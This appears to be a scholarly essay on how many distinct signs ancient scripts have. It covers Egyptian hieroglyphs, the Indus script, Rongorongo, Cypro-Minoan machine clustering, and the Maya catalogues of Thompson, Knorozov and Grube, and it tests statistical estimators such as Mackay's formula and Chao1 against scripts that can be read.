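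Many modern handbooks put the number of hieroglyphs at about 700 for earlier periods and more than 7,000 for temples of the Greek and Roman periods. Collombert, in *Combien y avait-il de hiéroglyphes ?*, traces both numbers to lists that scholars made for different purposes. The British Egyptologist Alan Gardiner included a sign list in his grammar of Middle Egyptian. It has 769 entries, or about 650 without the variants that make no difference to meaning. But Gardiner wanted only the most common signs, and said that he could easily have added many more. The larger number comes from a catalogue of printing type at the French archaeological institute in Cairo, which has 490 pages with about fifteen characters each, or some 7,350 in total.

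The first six characters in the catalogue show why it is so large. All six depict a seated man. One version has a closed front hand, another has an open front hand, and a third has the rear arm hanging down, and each version faces in two directions. A printer needs a separate piece of type for each of the six, but Collombert counts them as one sign because the differences don't change the sound or the meaning. Many of the catalogue's characters also come from monuments much older than the Greek period, so it would not give the number of late signs even if every character were a distinct sign.

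For his own estimate, Collombert counts two hieroglyphs as different only if they carry different sounds or meanings. A king in a white crown and a king in a red crown are two signs because the first goes with the word for the king of Upper Egypt and the second with the word for the king of Lower Egypt. Whether the king holds a whip or a sceptre makes no difference. Collombert also leaves out most joined signs that a reader could understand from their parts. By this standard, he finds more than 1,000 signs in the Pyramid Texts, religious inscriptions from the third millennium BC, and over 400 more in a quick survey of other texts from the same age. He estimates 1,500 to 2,000 signs for the early periods and 2,000 to 2,500 for the Greek and Roman period. This increase is far smaller than the supposed tenfold growth, and Collombert attributes most of it to the larger number of surviving late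 texts.

This definition works less well for signs that are pictures of what they mean. The word for "statue" could end with a picture of a standing statue or a squatting one, often to match the statue that carried the inscription. The word is the same either way, so the two pictures count as one sign under Collombert's definition, even though scribes chose between them on purpose. Collombert accepts that a looser definition would be legitimate and would produce thousands or even tens of thousands of signs.

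Collombert estimates that any sizeable body of texts from any period shares about 600 common signs and adds 200 to 500 of its own, for a total of 800 to 1,100. Champollion's count of 864 is within this range. It looks low beside the modern estimates mainly because those estimates try to cover everything scribes wrote over many centuries.

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number for use on computers, had 1,071 hieroglyphs in 2009 and has had about 5,000 since 2024. A 2016 proposal to add more used the Cairo catalogue's classification. Editors may want to print the exact form of a sign found on a monument, so a useful character set can have many more characters than there are signs by Collombert's definition. The Egyptian totals range from 650 to 7,350, but all are well above a few hundred, so the rule indicates a mixed script whichever total is used.

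### Unread scripts with rival totals

In the best-known dispute, over the Indus script, counts range from 398 signs to more than 700, but both numbers point to a mixed script, if the signs are writing at all. Iravatham Mahadevan's 1977 concordance, which indexes every sign in every text he had, contains 417 distinct signs. According to *The Indus Script*, Asko Parpola's list has 398, with 1,839 variants under them. Bryan Wells distinguishes 676, and *An Indus Concordance and Tamil Potsherds, Now Online* gives more than 700 for a database that he built with Andreas Fuls. New finds explain part of the difference, but Wells also counts separately some shapes that Mahadevan listed as variants. In the lecture *Signs of the Indus Script and their Variants*, Parpola argues that Wells and Fuls have mistaken variants for signs, and that we should expect shapes to change over 700 years.

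How a counter treats joined signs and added strokes matters more. Yadav and Vahia divided Mahadevan's 417 signs into 154 basic signs and 263 composites. In some composites they found ten other elements that never appear alone, as well as 21 kinds of added mark. A counter who split every composite would therefore have 154 + 10 + 21 = 185 elements, too many for a typical syllabary and rather few for a mixed script. In 1982 the archaeologist S. R. Rao accepted only 62 signs and read the script as an alphabet, although by the rule that number would suggest a syllabary.

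Yadav and Vahia tested whether scribes joined signs only to save space. If so, a compound should have the same neighbouring signs as its parts do when written side by side. Of 133 compounds made entirely of basic signs, only 28 had parts that also appeared side by side in the texts, and the neighbouring signs usually differed. One compound occurs 134 times and its parts occur side by side ten times, but the two forms share no neighbouring signs. Yadav and Vahia conclude that joining the signs changed or added to their meaning.

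The 28 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Indus texts average five signs, and many of these compounds occur only once or twice, so one would not expect them to share neighbouring signs with anything. One of the more common compounds, which includes the jar sign, ends its text in 94 of 126 cases, and the same parts written separately do so in six of eight. Both rates are about 75%, as one would expect if the two forms were equivalent, but the jar sign alone ends most of its texts anyway.

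A more basic limit is that the test cannot distinguish independent signs from combinations formed by rule. In Devanagari, a consonant with a vowel mark also has different neighbours from the bare consonant, and the mark never appears next to the consonant as a separate sign. Yadav and Vahia's method would therefore count hundreds of distinct signs in a script that has about fifty elements. They have good reason to think that the Indus composites are more than abbreviations, but this does not show whether the script had 400 independent signs or a much smaller set that scribes combined by rule.

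Sign counts for Rongorongo, the undeciphered script of Easter Island, differ even more. Thomas Barthel's 1958 catalogue lists about 600 shapes, which would suggest a mixed script. Konstantin Pozdniakov split joined shapes and merged variants, with help from long passages that several of the wooden tablets share. He reduced the list to 52 signs that cover nearly all the texts, which would suggest a syllabary. The island's language, Rapanui, has ten consonants and five vowels, so a syllabary for it needs 10 × 5 + 5 = 55 signs. The closeness of 52 to 55 would be stronger evidence if the decisions about each shape had come from the shared passages alone, because someone who expects a syllabary may stop splitting and merging at about this number.

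| Script and list | Distinct signs | Script type by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indus, S. R. Rao | 62 | syllabary |
| Indus, all composites split | 185 | unclear |
| Indus, Parpola | 398 | mixed |
| Indus, Mahadevan | 417 | mixed |
| Indus, Wells | 676 | mixed |
| Rongorongo, Barthel | about 600 | mixed |
| Rongorongo, Pozdniakov | 52 | syllabary |

### Grouping the shapes by machine

A computer program could at least apply the same standard to every shape, which human cataloguers often fail to do. In Olivier's edition of the Cypro-Minoan texts, several signs have an angular form on clay tablets and a longer one elsewhere, and he lists each pair as one sign. Three other shapes differ in the same way, but he lists them as three signs. Corazza, Tamburini and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised deep learning supports reclassification of Bronze age cypriot writing system*, tried to settle such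 cases with a neural network trained without the published sign list.

They collected 2,899 drawings of undamaged signs from 213 inscriptions. The network sorted the drawings into groups by shape. It also learned to predict, from the drawings on either side of each sign, whether that sign was a divider, a stroke that separates words or phrases. This gave it some information about which signs tend to begin or end a sequence. The researchers trained twenty versions of the network from different random starting points and combined their results.

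In the combined results, each drawing has a position, and similar drawings lie close together. Signs from clay tablets lay mostly at the outside and signs from other objects nearer the centre. For each of 32 signs that all specialists accept, Corazza and colleagues measured the step from its average position on other objects to its average position on tablets, then averaged these steps. If the average step reflects a general difference in style, it should lead from any sign's form on other objects to its form on tablets. They tested this on each of the 32 signs, using the average step from the other 31. The nearest tablet form was the correct one for 22 signs, compared with an average of about 0.5 for guessing. A version of the network that used only shapes got 21 right, so information about neighbouring signs helped very little here.

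They then applied the same step to 16 mergers that Valério had proposed. They report success in 11 of the 16, or 69%, and call this nearly identical to the 69% for accepted signs. But the 11 include a case where the proposed partner came second. If only first places count, the rates are 62.5% for the mergers (10 of 16) and 69% for accepted signs (22 of 32). If second places also count, the rates are 69% and 81%. With so few cases, these differences may be due to chance, but the rates are less similar than the paper suggests.

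The researchers also calculate that, for the largest group of proposed mergers, chance would produce this many successes about once in ten million trials. Chance is too easy a baseline, because Valério, one of the paper's authors, had proposed these mergers partly because the shapes looked alike. A network that compares shapes should therefore do much better than random guessing even if some of the mergers are wrong. A harder test would use pairs that look just as similar but are known to be different signs. The result still supports the view that tablets had their own style of writing, which weakens the case for several separate Cypro-Minoan scripts, but it is weaker evidence about any particular pair.

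The same team tested the approach on a script that people can read. In *Contextual Unsupervised Clustering of Signs for Ancient Writing Systems* (2022), they grouped 2,673 drawings from the later Cypriot syllabary, which has 56 syllable signs. The network scored 0.47 from shapes alone and 0.51 when it also used neighbouring signs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true signs and 0 is no better than chance, so the groups were far from a correct sign list. The researchers also had to choose how similar two drawings must be to go in the same group, and a stricter limit produces more groups. A program of this kind can compare proposed mergers, but it can't determine the number of signs unless someone sets that limit.

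More recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Signs of the Past, Patterns of the Present* (2025) deals with classifying Old Babylonian cuneiform automatically, and *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) with learning the shapes of cuneiform signs. Specialists can already read cuneiform, so they can check such programs against a sign list. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) uses computer vision to compare the shapes of the Indus script with those of other scripts, but it starts from a list of 419 signs and so keeps Mahadevan's decisions about which shapes are the same sign.

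## Estimating the whole inventory from the texts that survive

Even a sign list that every specialist accepts contains only the signs in surviving texts. Scribes may have used others on objects that have perished or are still buried, and rare signs are the most likely to be missing. Removing texts from the Indus corpus has a similar effect on a small scale. *Statistical analysis of the Indus script using n-grams* (2009) describes a version of Mahadevan's corpus without its duplicate, damaged and multi-line texts. This smaller corpus lacks 40 of his 417 signs, and 33 of those 40 occurred only once in the full one.

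### How the number of distinct signs grows

How soon a text stops adding new signs as it gets longer depends on how many signs the script has and how evenly scribes use them. *How Not to Decipher the Phaistos Disc* (Duhoux 2000) compares texts of about 240 sign occurrences in several scripts. Such a text usually has 20 to 30 distinct signs in an alphabet like the English one, 40 to 45 in the Cypriot syllabary, 50 to 53 in Linear B, 64 in Sumerian cuneiform and about 145 in Chinese. The Carian inscription from Kaunos is about as long, and its 27 distinct signs fall in the range for an alphabet, as Bossert argued.

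The differences grow in longer texts. An English text of a few thousand letters normally contains all or nearly all of the alphabet, and from then on the curve is flat. Chinese takes far longer to level off. *Scaling Laws in Human Language* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2012) reports that the number of distinct characters at first rises in proportion to the length of the text, then much more slowly, as the logarithm of the length, and finally hardly at all. One eighteenth-century novel has 4,239 distinct characters in a text of 727,601, while a collection of 57,755 books has 12,800 in about 3.4 billion.

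The number of distinct words grows even faster. It follows Heaps' law, which *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) defines as growth in proportion to a power of the text's length, with an exponent between 0 and 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a text four times as long has twice as many distinct words. In a script with many logograms, the number of distinct signs shares some of this growth, because a new word may need a new sign.

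### Mackay's formula and the Phaistos Disc

The Phaistos Disc, a clay disc excavated in 1908 from a Minoan palace on Crete, has 241 legible sign occurrences and 45 distinct signs, and nobody can read it. Its maker pressed each sign into the clay with a stamp, so the full inventory was once a set of stamps. In *On the Type-Fount of the Phaistos Disc*, the British crystallographer Mackay (1964) used the frequencies of the signs to estimate that this set included about ten stamps whose signs do not appear on the disc. Mackay checked the method on several known scripts.

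Duhoux gives the formula as L²/(L − M) − L, where L is the number of sign occurrences and M the number of distinct signs in the text. This simplifies to an estimate of N, the full inventory:

N = LM / (L − M)

For the disc, this is 241 × 45 / (241 − 45) = 10,845 / 196, or about 55.

The formula follows from assuming that the growth curve is M = NL / (N + L). Multiplying both sides by N + L gives MN + ML = NL, so ML = N(L − M), and dividing by L − M gives the estimate of N. On this curve, a very short text repeats almost no signs, a text whose length L equals N contains half the inventory, and a very long text contains nearly all of it.

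Real scripts need not follow this curve. It is a special case of a formula that Lü and colleagues derived for Chinese characters. In their model a writer is more likely to choose a character the more often it has already appeared, and a number ε sets how much chance the unused characters have. In Mackay's symbols, the result is

M = N [1 − (εN / (εN + L))^ε]

Setting ε to 1 gives Mackay's curve. A smaller ε makes the frequencies more uneven, with a few very common signs and many rare ones, so more of the inventory is missing from the surviving texts. If ε is 0.5, the estimated inventory for the same 241 occurrences and 45 distinct signs is 70.

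The disc has too little text to show whether the full inventory had 55 signs or 70. Nine of its signs occur once and eight occur twice, which is close enough to the counts expected from either size. With 55 signs and ε at 1, the expected counts are about eight and seven, and with 70 signs and ε at 0.5, they are about eleven and seven.

Scripts that people can read provide a better test. The table applies Mackay's formula to Duhoux's figures for texts as long as the disc.

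| Script | Distinct signs in about 241 occurrences | Mackay's estimate | Actual inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypriot syllabary | 40–45 | 48–55 | 56 |
| Linear B | 50–53 | 63–68 | 89 syllable signs |
| Sumerian cuneiform | 64 | 87 | several hundred |
| Chinese | about 145 | about 364 | several thousand |
| Phaistos Disc | 45 | 55 | unknown |

The formula is nearly right for the Cypriot syllabary, about a quarter too low for Linear B, and useless for cuneiform and Chinese. The cuneiform result is the most worrying, because an estimate of 87 signs would suggest a syllabary, when the script is in fact mixed. The formula works better with more text from a syllabary. The blog post *How many Linear A signs do we have?* (2010) counts 77 distinct sound signs in about 2,000 sign occurrences from the Linear A tablets of Haghia Triada. The formula estimates a total of 80, and specialists recognise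 80 to 85. But the count excludes logograms, which is possible only if one already knows which signs are logograms.

Duhoux uses the formula to argue against Jean Faucounau, who had read the disc as Greek and put its inventory at 88 or 95 signs. Faucounau objected that the formula is unreliable for a script with many rare signs, and pointed to the nine signs that occur only once on the disc. Duhoux replies that a stretch of 243 signs on a Cypriot bronze tablet also has nine signs that occur only once. From that stretch, the formula estimates an inventory of about 51 signs, which is five too few, so Duhoux adds five to the formula's estimate of 55 for the disc to get about 60.

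The reply shows that nine once-only signs are not unusual in a syllabary. The correction of five is less secure, because it comes from one comparison with one script. Linear B has 1.3 to 1.4 times as many syllable signs as the formula predicts, and applying that ratio to the disc would give 72 to 78 signs. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the script type, since every figure from 55 to Faucounau's 95 is in the usual range for a syllabary. The disc's 45 distinct signs are also well below the 64 in a cuneiform text of the same length.

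The size of the inventory matters more for the chance of reading the disc. Cryptographers estimate how long a text must be before only one reading fits it. Elizabeth Barber assumed a syllabary of 100 signs and calculated a minimum of 225 sign occurrences, which the disc barely exceeds. Duhoux points out that the prospects would be better if the syllabary had about 60 signs.

### The same formula on the Rosetta Stone

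By Champollion's count, the hieroglyphic text of the Rosetta Stone has 1,419 sign occurrences, almost six times as many as the disc. With the doubtful figure of 66 distinct signs, Mackay's formula gives an estimated inventory of 1,419 × 66 / 1,353, or about 69 signs. With the likelier figure of 166, it gives 1,419 × 166 / 1,253, or about 188. Both estimates are far below the 864 signs in Champollion's general list.

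The gap is too large for a miscount to explain. If Egyptian had 864 signs and followed Mackay's curve, 1,419 occurrences would contain about 540 distinct signs, more than three times the actual 166. Egyptian scribes used their signs much more unevenly than the curve implies. Common signs for one or two consonants recur in every line, while hundreds of others appear only in a particular word. The formula of Lü and colleagues can predict 166 distinct signs from an inventory of 864 if ε is about 0.065, but finding that value requires already knowing the size of the inventory.

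The stone also carries a single decree, about a king's generosity to the temples and the honours that priests voted him in return. A medical recipe or a list of tools would need signs that do not appear in the decree, and a longer decree would not have supplied many of them. The Chinese novel of 727,601 characters is an extreme example. It contains 4,239 distinct characters, and Mackay's formula adds only 25 more, although Chinese books contain thousands more. At best, the formula estimates the number of signs available for texts of the same kind.

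### Estimates from the rarest signs

Mackay's formula uses only the two totals. Two better methods also use f1, the number of signs that occur exactly once, and one of them also uses f2, the number that occur exactly twice.

The statistician I. J. Good published the first in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates coverage, which is the chance that the next sign occurrence will be a sign already on the list:

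coverage = 1 − f1 / L

If we remove one occurrence from the text, its sign still appears in the rest unless that was its only occurrence. If we do this separately for each of the L occurrences, the removed sign is missing from the rest f1 times, so f1 / L estimates how often a further occurrence would be a new sign.

In the seventeen letters of *The cat sat on the mat*, five letters occur once (c, s, o, n and m) and two occur twice (h and e). The estimated coverage is 1 − 5/17, or 71%. The sentence's nine distinct letters make up a little over 60% of the letters in ordinary English text, so the estimate is fairly good for such a short sample.

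The other method, Chao1, comes from a 1984 paper by Anne Chao. It gives a lower bound on the inventory, where S is the number of distinct signs seen:

inventory ≥ S + f1² / (2 f2)

Suppose that all the rare signs are equally common, each occurring λ times on average in a text of this length. By the usual formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution), the number of signs seen once (f1) is λ times the number not seen at all, and the number seen twice (f2) is λ/2 times the number seen once. So λ is 2 f2 / f1, and the number of unseen signs is f1 / λ, or f1² / (2 f2). If some of the rare signs are rarer than others, more of them will be missing than this, so the result is a minimum. It can still be too high in a particular sample by chance.

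For the cat sentence, the lower bound is 9 + 25/4, or about 15 letters. The true number is 26, so the bound is correct but not very informative. For the Phaistos Disc, coverage is 1 − 9/241, or 96%, and Chao1 gives 45 + 81/16, or about 50 signs.

Both methods assume that sign occurrences are independent and that each sign's probability stays the same throughout. No real text fits these assumptions, and formulaic texts fit them especially badly. When *The moth ate the oats* is added, only c and n occur once, and only s and m occur twice. Estimated coverage rises to 94% and the lower bound drops from 15 letters to 10, although the second sentence has no new letters. Repeating the same material makes a sample look nearly complete. This is a serious problem for seals, dedications and royal titles, which make up much of what survives in many ancient scripts.

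*How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (Nair, 2026) uses a digital corpus of 2,511 Indus inscriptions, 595 of which (24%) exactly duplicate another text. If a sign appears in only one text and that text survives in two copies, the sign moves from f1 to f2, which lowers both methods' estimates of the number of missing signs. Nair removes the duplicates for this sort of reason. But some copies may have been separate decisions to write the same thing, so there is no obviously correct number of independent texts.

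Nair counts 584 distinct signs, 194 of which occur once, in 11,110 sign occurrences, so coverage is about 98%. (The 11,110 seems to include duplicate texts, since 1,916 different texts averaging 4.4 signs would have only about 8,400 occurrences, but coverage would still be almost 98%.) A newly excavated Indus seal will therefore probably have only known signs on it. Many signs could still be missing, because a hundred signs that together make up 1% of all writing would hardly affect coverage.

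Coverage can also be low. *How many symbols are in a script?* (2017), a blog post, considers the unread ciphers of Henry Debosnys, who was hanged for murder in New York State in 1883. The ciphers contain 1,188 sign occurrences, and 277 signs occur once, so coverage is only 77%. The post estimates a full inventory of about 1,500 signs, assuming that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, a regular pattern in which a few items are common and many are rare. Nearly a quarter of any further text would probably be new signs, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

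Deciding which shapes are the same sign affects these methods even more than it affects a simple count. A rare variant that an editor wrongly lists as a separate sign usually adds one to f1, and Chao1 squares f1. Nair merged the 200 pairs of Indus signs that were most alike in where they occurred in a text. This reduced the total by about a third, from 584 signs to 384, but reduced the number occurring once by more than half, from 194 to 81. If f2 had stayed the same, the estimated number of unseen signs would have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier value.

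### What a growth curve adds to a total

A scholar who has the texts can count the distinct signs after the first hundred occurrences, the first thousand and so on, and see whether the number is still rising. A sound formula for the inventory should give about the same estimate at each point. Nair's figures for separate sites allow a rough version of this check. In the table, the number of sign occurrences is the number of texts multiplied by their average length, and the inventory estimates come from applying Mackay's formula.

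| Indus texts | Sign occurrences | Distinct signs | Mackay's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lothal | about 370 | 100 | about 140 |
| Harappa | about 3,700 | 333 | about 370 |
| Mohenjo-daro | about 5,800 | 464 | about 500 |
| All sites | 11,110 | 584 | about 620 |

Someone who had only the texts from Lothal would have predicted about 140 signs, and each larger corpus would have raised that estimate. There is no better reason to treat the estimate of 620 as final. Differences between sites explain some of the rise, but Mackay's formula also fails a test that doesn't depend on those differences. The slope at the end of a growth curve is the chance that the next occurrence is a new sign. Good's method estimates this chance as f1 / L, where f1 is the number of signs that occur once. On Mackay's curve the slope is (M / L)², so f1 should be about M² / L. This formula predicts 8.4 signs occurring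 once on the Phaistos Disc, which has nine, but only 31 in the Indus corpus, which has 194.

The historian Steve Farmer has used the growth of the Indus corpus to argue that its signs are not writing. In *A Prediction Concerning Statistical Findings in Volume III* (2003), he expects signs seen once in a real script to turn up again as excavators find more texts, so that their share of the sign list falls. He reports that among Indus signs this share has risen over 130 years of discoveries, and infers that people invented some symbols on the spot and never used them again. He predicted that new finds would not lower the share, and added in 2009 that they had confirmed this, but gave no figures.

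The test is a good idea, but it requires the same sign list throughout, as Farmer recognises. In Mahadevan's concordance, 112 of 417 signs occur once, or 27%. In Nair's more recent corpus, 194 of 584 do, or 33%. This looks like the rise Farmer describes, but Nair's sign list also separates more shapes. When Nair merges similar signs until 434 remain, 113 of them occur once, or 26%. These mergers are artificial because Nair chose them by position in the text without checking the shapes, but they show that a finer sign list could produce the whole increase. A share that stayed near 27% while the corpus grew would also be weak evidence against writing, because in a script with many logograms, new texts keep adding rare signs even as some of the old ones recur.

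Recent work also gives reasons to doubt more elaborate extrapolations. *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (Raghavendra, 2026) discusses three statistical models that Michael Oakes applied to the Indus signs in 2019. The models are designed for collections with many rare items, such as the words of a language. A standard test rejects all three as poor fits to the sign frequencies, so any inventory calculated from them would depend on a curve that does not match the existing texts.

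Raghavendra also built an artificial corpus of 3,000 seal-like texts, whose signs stand for things like gods, guilds and goods, never for sounds or words. The same three models fail on it too. It has 419 distinct signs in 13,717 occurrences, close to the numbers for the Indus script, and its full inventory is known to be 450 signs. Mackay's formula gives 432, which accounts for 13 of the 31 missing signs. An estimate can therefore be quite close to the true number of signs in a system that does not write a language.

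## From inventory to script type: the Maya counts

Maya scribes wrote in hieroglyphs for about fifteen hundred years, in what are now southern Mexico, Guatemala and neighbouring countries. Spanish friars burned most of their books in the sixteenth century, and only a handful survive. But archaeologists have found many inscriptions on stone, so scholars had far more text than they had for the Phaistos Disc. By 1950 specialists could read the dates and recognise the glyphs of many gods and animals, but they mostly didn't know how the words sounded and still disagreed about what kind of script it was.

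J. Eric S. Thompson, the British archaeologist who dominated the field, and Yuri Knorozov both used the number of signs to argue what kind of script Maya was. Thompson thought it was logographic, while Knorozov concluded it was mixed. Thompson was wrong, although the first step of his argument was sound.

### Two arguments by elimination

Thompson's *A Catalog of Maya Hieroglyphs* (1962) lists signs from both the inscriptions and the books. According to Nikolai Grube, a German epigrapher who later made his own count, Thompson put the inventory at 750 signs, judged this too many for a syllabary, and concluded that the script had to be logographic.

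According to Grube, Knorozov found about 400 Maya signs. He concluded that a script of this size could be neither purely logographic nor purely syllabic or alphabetic. It has too few signs for the words of a language and too many for its sounds or simple syllables, so it must combine word signs with sound signs.

Knorozov's *The Problem of Deciphering Mayan Writing*, an article from the early 1960s, gives a more general rule. If a script has about thirty signs, each usually stands for a single sound. If it has several hundred, that alone is enough to conclude that they stand for morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Thompson could have agreed with this. Knorozov then adds that real scripts are never pure, and that scripts with word signs also use silent classifying signs and signs for syllables.

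Knorozov based this addition on his knowledge of other scripts, not on the number of signs. *The Problem of the Study of the Maya Hieroglyphic Writing* (Knorozov 1958) had already put Maya in the same class as Egyptian, Chinese and Sumerian. He thought that statistics could also reveal the mixture, but the useful statistic would presumably be the number of signs that scribes used per word, which a sign list does not provide.

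### Knorozov's argument before he had a number

Knorozov had in fact concluded that the script was mixed about ten years earlier. Knorozov (1952), in *Древняя письменность Центральной Америки* ("The Ancient Writing of Central America"), gives no total for the Maya signs. He argues by elimination there too, but from the history of writing:

1. No people has ever used a script made up wholly or mainly of ideographic signs.
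2. No priesthood with a monopoly on writing has ever created an alphabet, and Spanish sources report that Maya priests had such a monopoly. The script is therefore not purely phonetic.
3. It must therefore be "hieroglyphic", which for Knorozov means that it combines word signs, sound signs and silent classifying signs.

The first premise is good, and Adiego's failure to find a complete script of logograms supports it. The second is much weaker. Even if no priests ever invented a purely phonetic script, they could have adopted one from somebody else and kept it to themselves. The priests' monopoly was also less strict than Knorozov claims. His main source, Diego de Landa, the Franciscan who burned Maya books and then wrote an account of Maya life, reports that some nobles learned the priests' sciences too.

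The article's comparison with Egyptian and Chinese is its more useful part. Knorozov had studied Egyptology in Moscow and, as Zender stresses, knew Champollion's approach well. He shows that a single sign can serve all three functions. The Egyptian picture of a house stands for the word *pr*, "house". In *pr.t*, "winter", it helps spell the sound. At the end of the word for "storehouse", it is silent and shows that the word refers to a building. The Chinese character for "woman", *nǚ*, likewise stands for that word on its own, marks the meaning in the character for "elder sister", *jiě*, and suggests the sound in the character for "slave", *nú*.

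A sign list has one entry for the Egyptian house sign, although the sign can be a logogram, a sound sign or a determinative. So nobody can divide an inventory neatly into logograms and sound signs, even in a script that people read fluently.

Three years later, Knorozov (1955), in *Письменность древних майя* ("The Writing of the Ancient Maya"), estimated that the surviving books contain about 270 signs. Some occur only in isolated cases. He put the number in common use at about 170 and classed most of those as phonetic. By then he had been assigning sounds to signs for years, so the total can hardly have persuaded him. As Zender remarks, scholars have compiled sign catalogues after the first decipherment of a script about as often as before it.

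### The option that Thompson left out

Thompson started from 750 signs and Knorozov from 400, but they would have disagreed even if they had used the same count. Even 400 signs are too many for an ordinary syllabary, so Thompson would still have called the script logographic. Knorozov would still have called it mixed, because 750 signs are too few for the words of a language.

An argument by elimination works only if the list of options is complete. Thompson's list did not include a mixed script, an omission that Grube finds ironic. Thompson also asked only whether 750 signs were too many for a syllabary, and apparently not whether they were too few for a purely logographic script. That is too few, since even Chinese, which is not purely logographic, needs several thousand. If Thompson had applied both tests, he would have eliminated every option on his list and seen that one was missing.

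Thompson accepted that a Maya sign could stand for something other than the word it pictured. His *Pictorial Synonyms and Homonyms in the Maya Dresden Codex* treats rebus glyphs as an established part of Maya writing. A rebus uses the picture of one word to write another that sounds the same. His example is the Spanish word *soldado*, "soldier", which one could write with a sun (*sol*) and a die (*dado*).

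Rebuses reduce the number of signs a word script needs, because one sign can serve for every word with the same sound. Many Mayan roots consist of a consonant, a vowel and another consonant. About twenty consonants and five vowels give 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible roots of this shape. If the language used half of them, a scribe who ignored meaning could write those roots with 1,000 signs, which is not far above Thompson's count of 750.

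A script in which scribes regularly choose signs for their sound is not purely logographic. Thompson (1950) himself describes a clear case of such a choice in *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing*. At Quirigua, a moon sign replaces a bracket-shaped sign. Landa gives the bracket the sound *u*, and Thompson thinks that both signs stand for *u*, the Mayan word for "his", "her" or "its". He infers that the scribes used the moon for its sound alone. Thompson therefore knew of sound signs, which are the main component of a mixed script, but he regarded them as an occasional device. His main mistake was not asking whether they were a regular part of the system.

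Thompson and Knorozov also both assumed that the signs of a syllabary stand for simple syllables, which leaves a gap in their arguments. In 1955 Knorozov himself thought that some Maya signs stood for closed syllables such as *bal* and *nal*, with a consonant at each end. A script made up entirely of such signs could have 400 of them, or 750. Nobody now thinks that Maya was such a script, but the sign count does not rule it out.

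### Affixes and main signs

Thompson's higher total is partly due to how he sorted the signs. Maya scribes arranged signs in roughly square blocks, often with small signs around a larger one. Thompson called the small ones affixes and the large ones main signs. He numbered affixes from 1 to 370, main signs from 501 to 856, and portraits from 1000 to 1087, which makes 370 + 356 + 88 = 814 numbers. He presumably estimated the total at 750 because some signs appear in the catalogue twice.

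Thompson had already explained in 1950 why the division between main signs and affixes was unreliable. In principle any affix could become a main sign. He thought no firm rule could distinguish a main sign with an affix from two joined main signs, and he doubted that the Maya always made the distinction. Scribes compressed main signs into affixes when they had a lot of text and little room, and did the reverse when they had space to spare.

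In one block at Chichén Itzá that spells the month name Yax, the "prefix" is the largest element, although it is normally about half the size of the main sign. Thompson admits that without other examples of the month he would have taken the prefix for the main sign. An affix could also take a more elaborate form, such as a head, when it stood alone, so a cataloguer could easily give one sign two or three numbers.

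The division into affixes and main signs also does not depend on whether a sign stands for a word or a syllable. Epigraphers now read affix 109 as a logogram for *chak*, "red" or "great", and affix 110 as the syllable *ko*. Main sign 758, the head of a rodent, can stand for the syllable *ch'o*.

In the extreme case, if all 370 affixes were only smaller forms of main signs or portraits, the catalogue would have 356 + 88 = 444 signs, close to Knorozov's 400. The treatment of affixes could account for most of the difference between the two men's counts. The lower count would still not support Thompson's conclusion, because a purely logographic script is even less plausible with 444 signs than with 750.

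A cataloguer who merged affixes with main signs too freely would make the opposite mistake. In the seventh century, Maya scribes began to add second signs for syllables that already had one. According to Grube, the new sign tended to be a main sign if the old one was an affix, and vice versa, so that scribes had a sign of the right size for any space. The two signs in each pair are homophones, so they count separately. The syllable *to* is especially hard to count because its old affix sits on top of another element to form a new main sign, also read *to*. One could count the combination as a new sign or as the old sign with something added.

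### Counting the signs in use at one time

Grube avoided the problem of sizes by treating every sign the same way, whether affix, main sign, portrait or full figure. In a paper given in 1989 and published in 1994, he used a computerised list that recorded the first and last dates each sign appears. He found 650 to 700 signs in all, fewer than most epigraphers expected.

Grube found that the number of these signs in use at one time never exceeded 400 and averaged 250 to 300 between about AD 435 and 909. Many were local, so an individual scribe probably needed to know no more than 250.

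| Maya signs | Who counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All periods | Thompson | 750 |
| All periods | Grube | 650 to 700 |
| The script in general | Knorozov | about 400 |
| In use at one time, maximum | Grube | just under 400 |
| In use at one time, average | Grube | 250 to 300 |
| Surviving books | Grube | about 300 |
| Surviving books | Knorozov | about 270 |
| Inscriptions of Chichén Itzá | Grube | about 220 |

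The two totals for the books agree well, although Knorozov and Grube worked more than thirty years apart. The larger disagreements arise mostly because the counts cover different lengths of time. A similar list for English would include þ, ð and other letters that scribes stopped using centuries ago, and no reader of English has ever needed every letter on it at once.

The number of signs in use at one time is a better guide to the type of script than the total, because a script has to work for the people using it. But it is also less decisive. By Zender's rule, a total of 700 signs clearly indicates a mixed script, while a scribe's 250 signs are near the boundary and the 170 common signs in the books fall in a range the rule does not cover. Grube nevertheless takes the small number as a strong argument for a logosyllabic script, because it makes a purely logographic one so hard to believe.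 This is a good argument against Thompson, but a weaker one against someone who thinks the signs stand for closed syllables.

The dates are more informative than the totals. Grube measures how long signs stayed in use in katuns, Maya periods of 7,200 days, or just under twenty years. Logograms lasted nine katuns on average, or about 177 years, and syllable signs lasted twenty and a half, or about 404 years. Some 240 signs appear for one katun or less, and all of those that epigraphers can read are logograms. Another 85 signs appear both in the earliest Maya texts and in the books, which date from the last centuries before the Spanish conquest. Half of these are known syllable signs.

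One would expect this pattern in a mixed script, because scribes have little need for more sound signs once the existing ones cover the language's syllables, but there is always something new to make a logogram for. More than fifty signs entered the script between about 514 and 534, most of them logograms, and Grube connects them with political upheaval. About eighty more followed soon after 652, when new titles for rulers and nobles also appeared. These did include many syllable signs, but mainly second signs for syllables that already had one. The script reached its maximum of almost 400 signs around 711.

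Some of the difference in lifespans is probably an illusion. Grube could measure only the time between a sign's first and last surviving examples, which depends on how common the sign is. Suppose two signs were each in use for 400 years, and their surviving examples are scattered at random over that time. For *n* examples, the average gap between the first and the last is 400 × (n − 1) / (n + 1) years. A sign with two surviving examples would seem to have lasted about 133 years, and a sign with twenty about 362. Syllable signs recur in many different words, so they are more common and will seem to have been in use longer.

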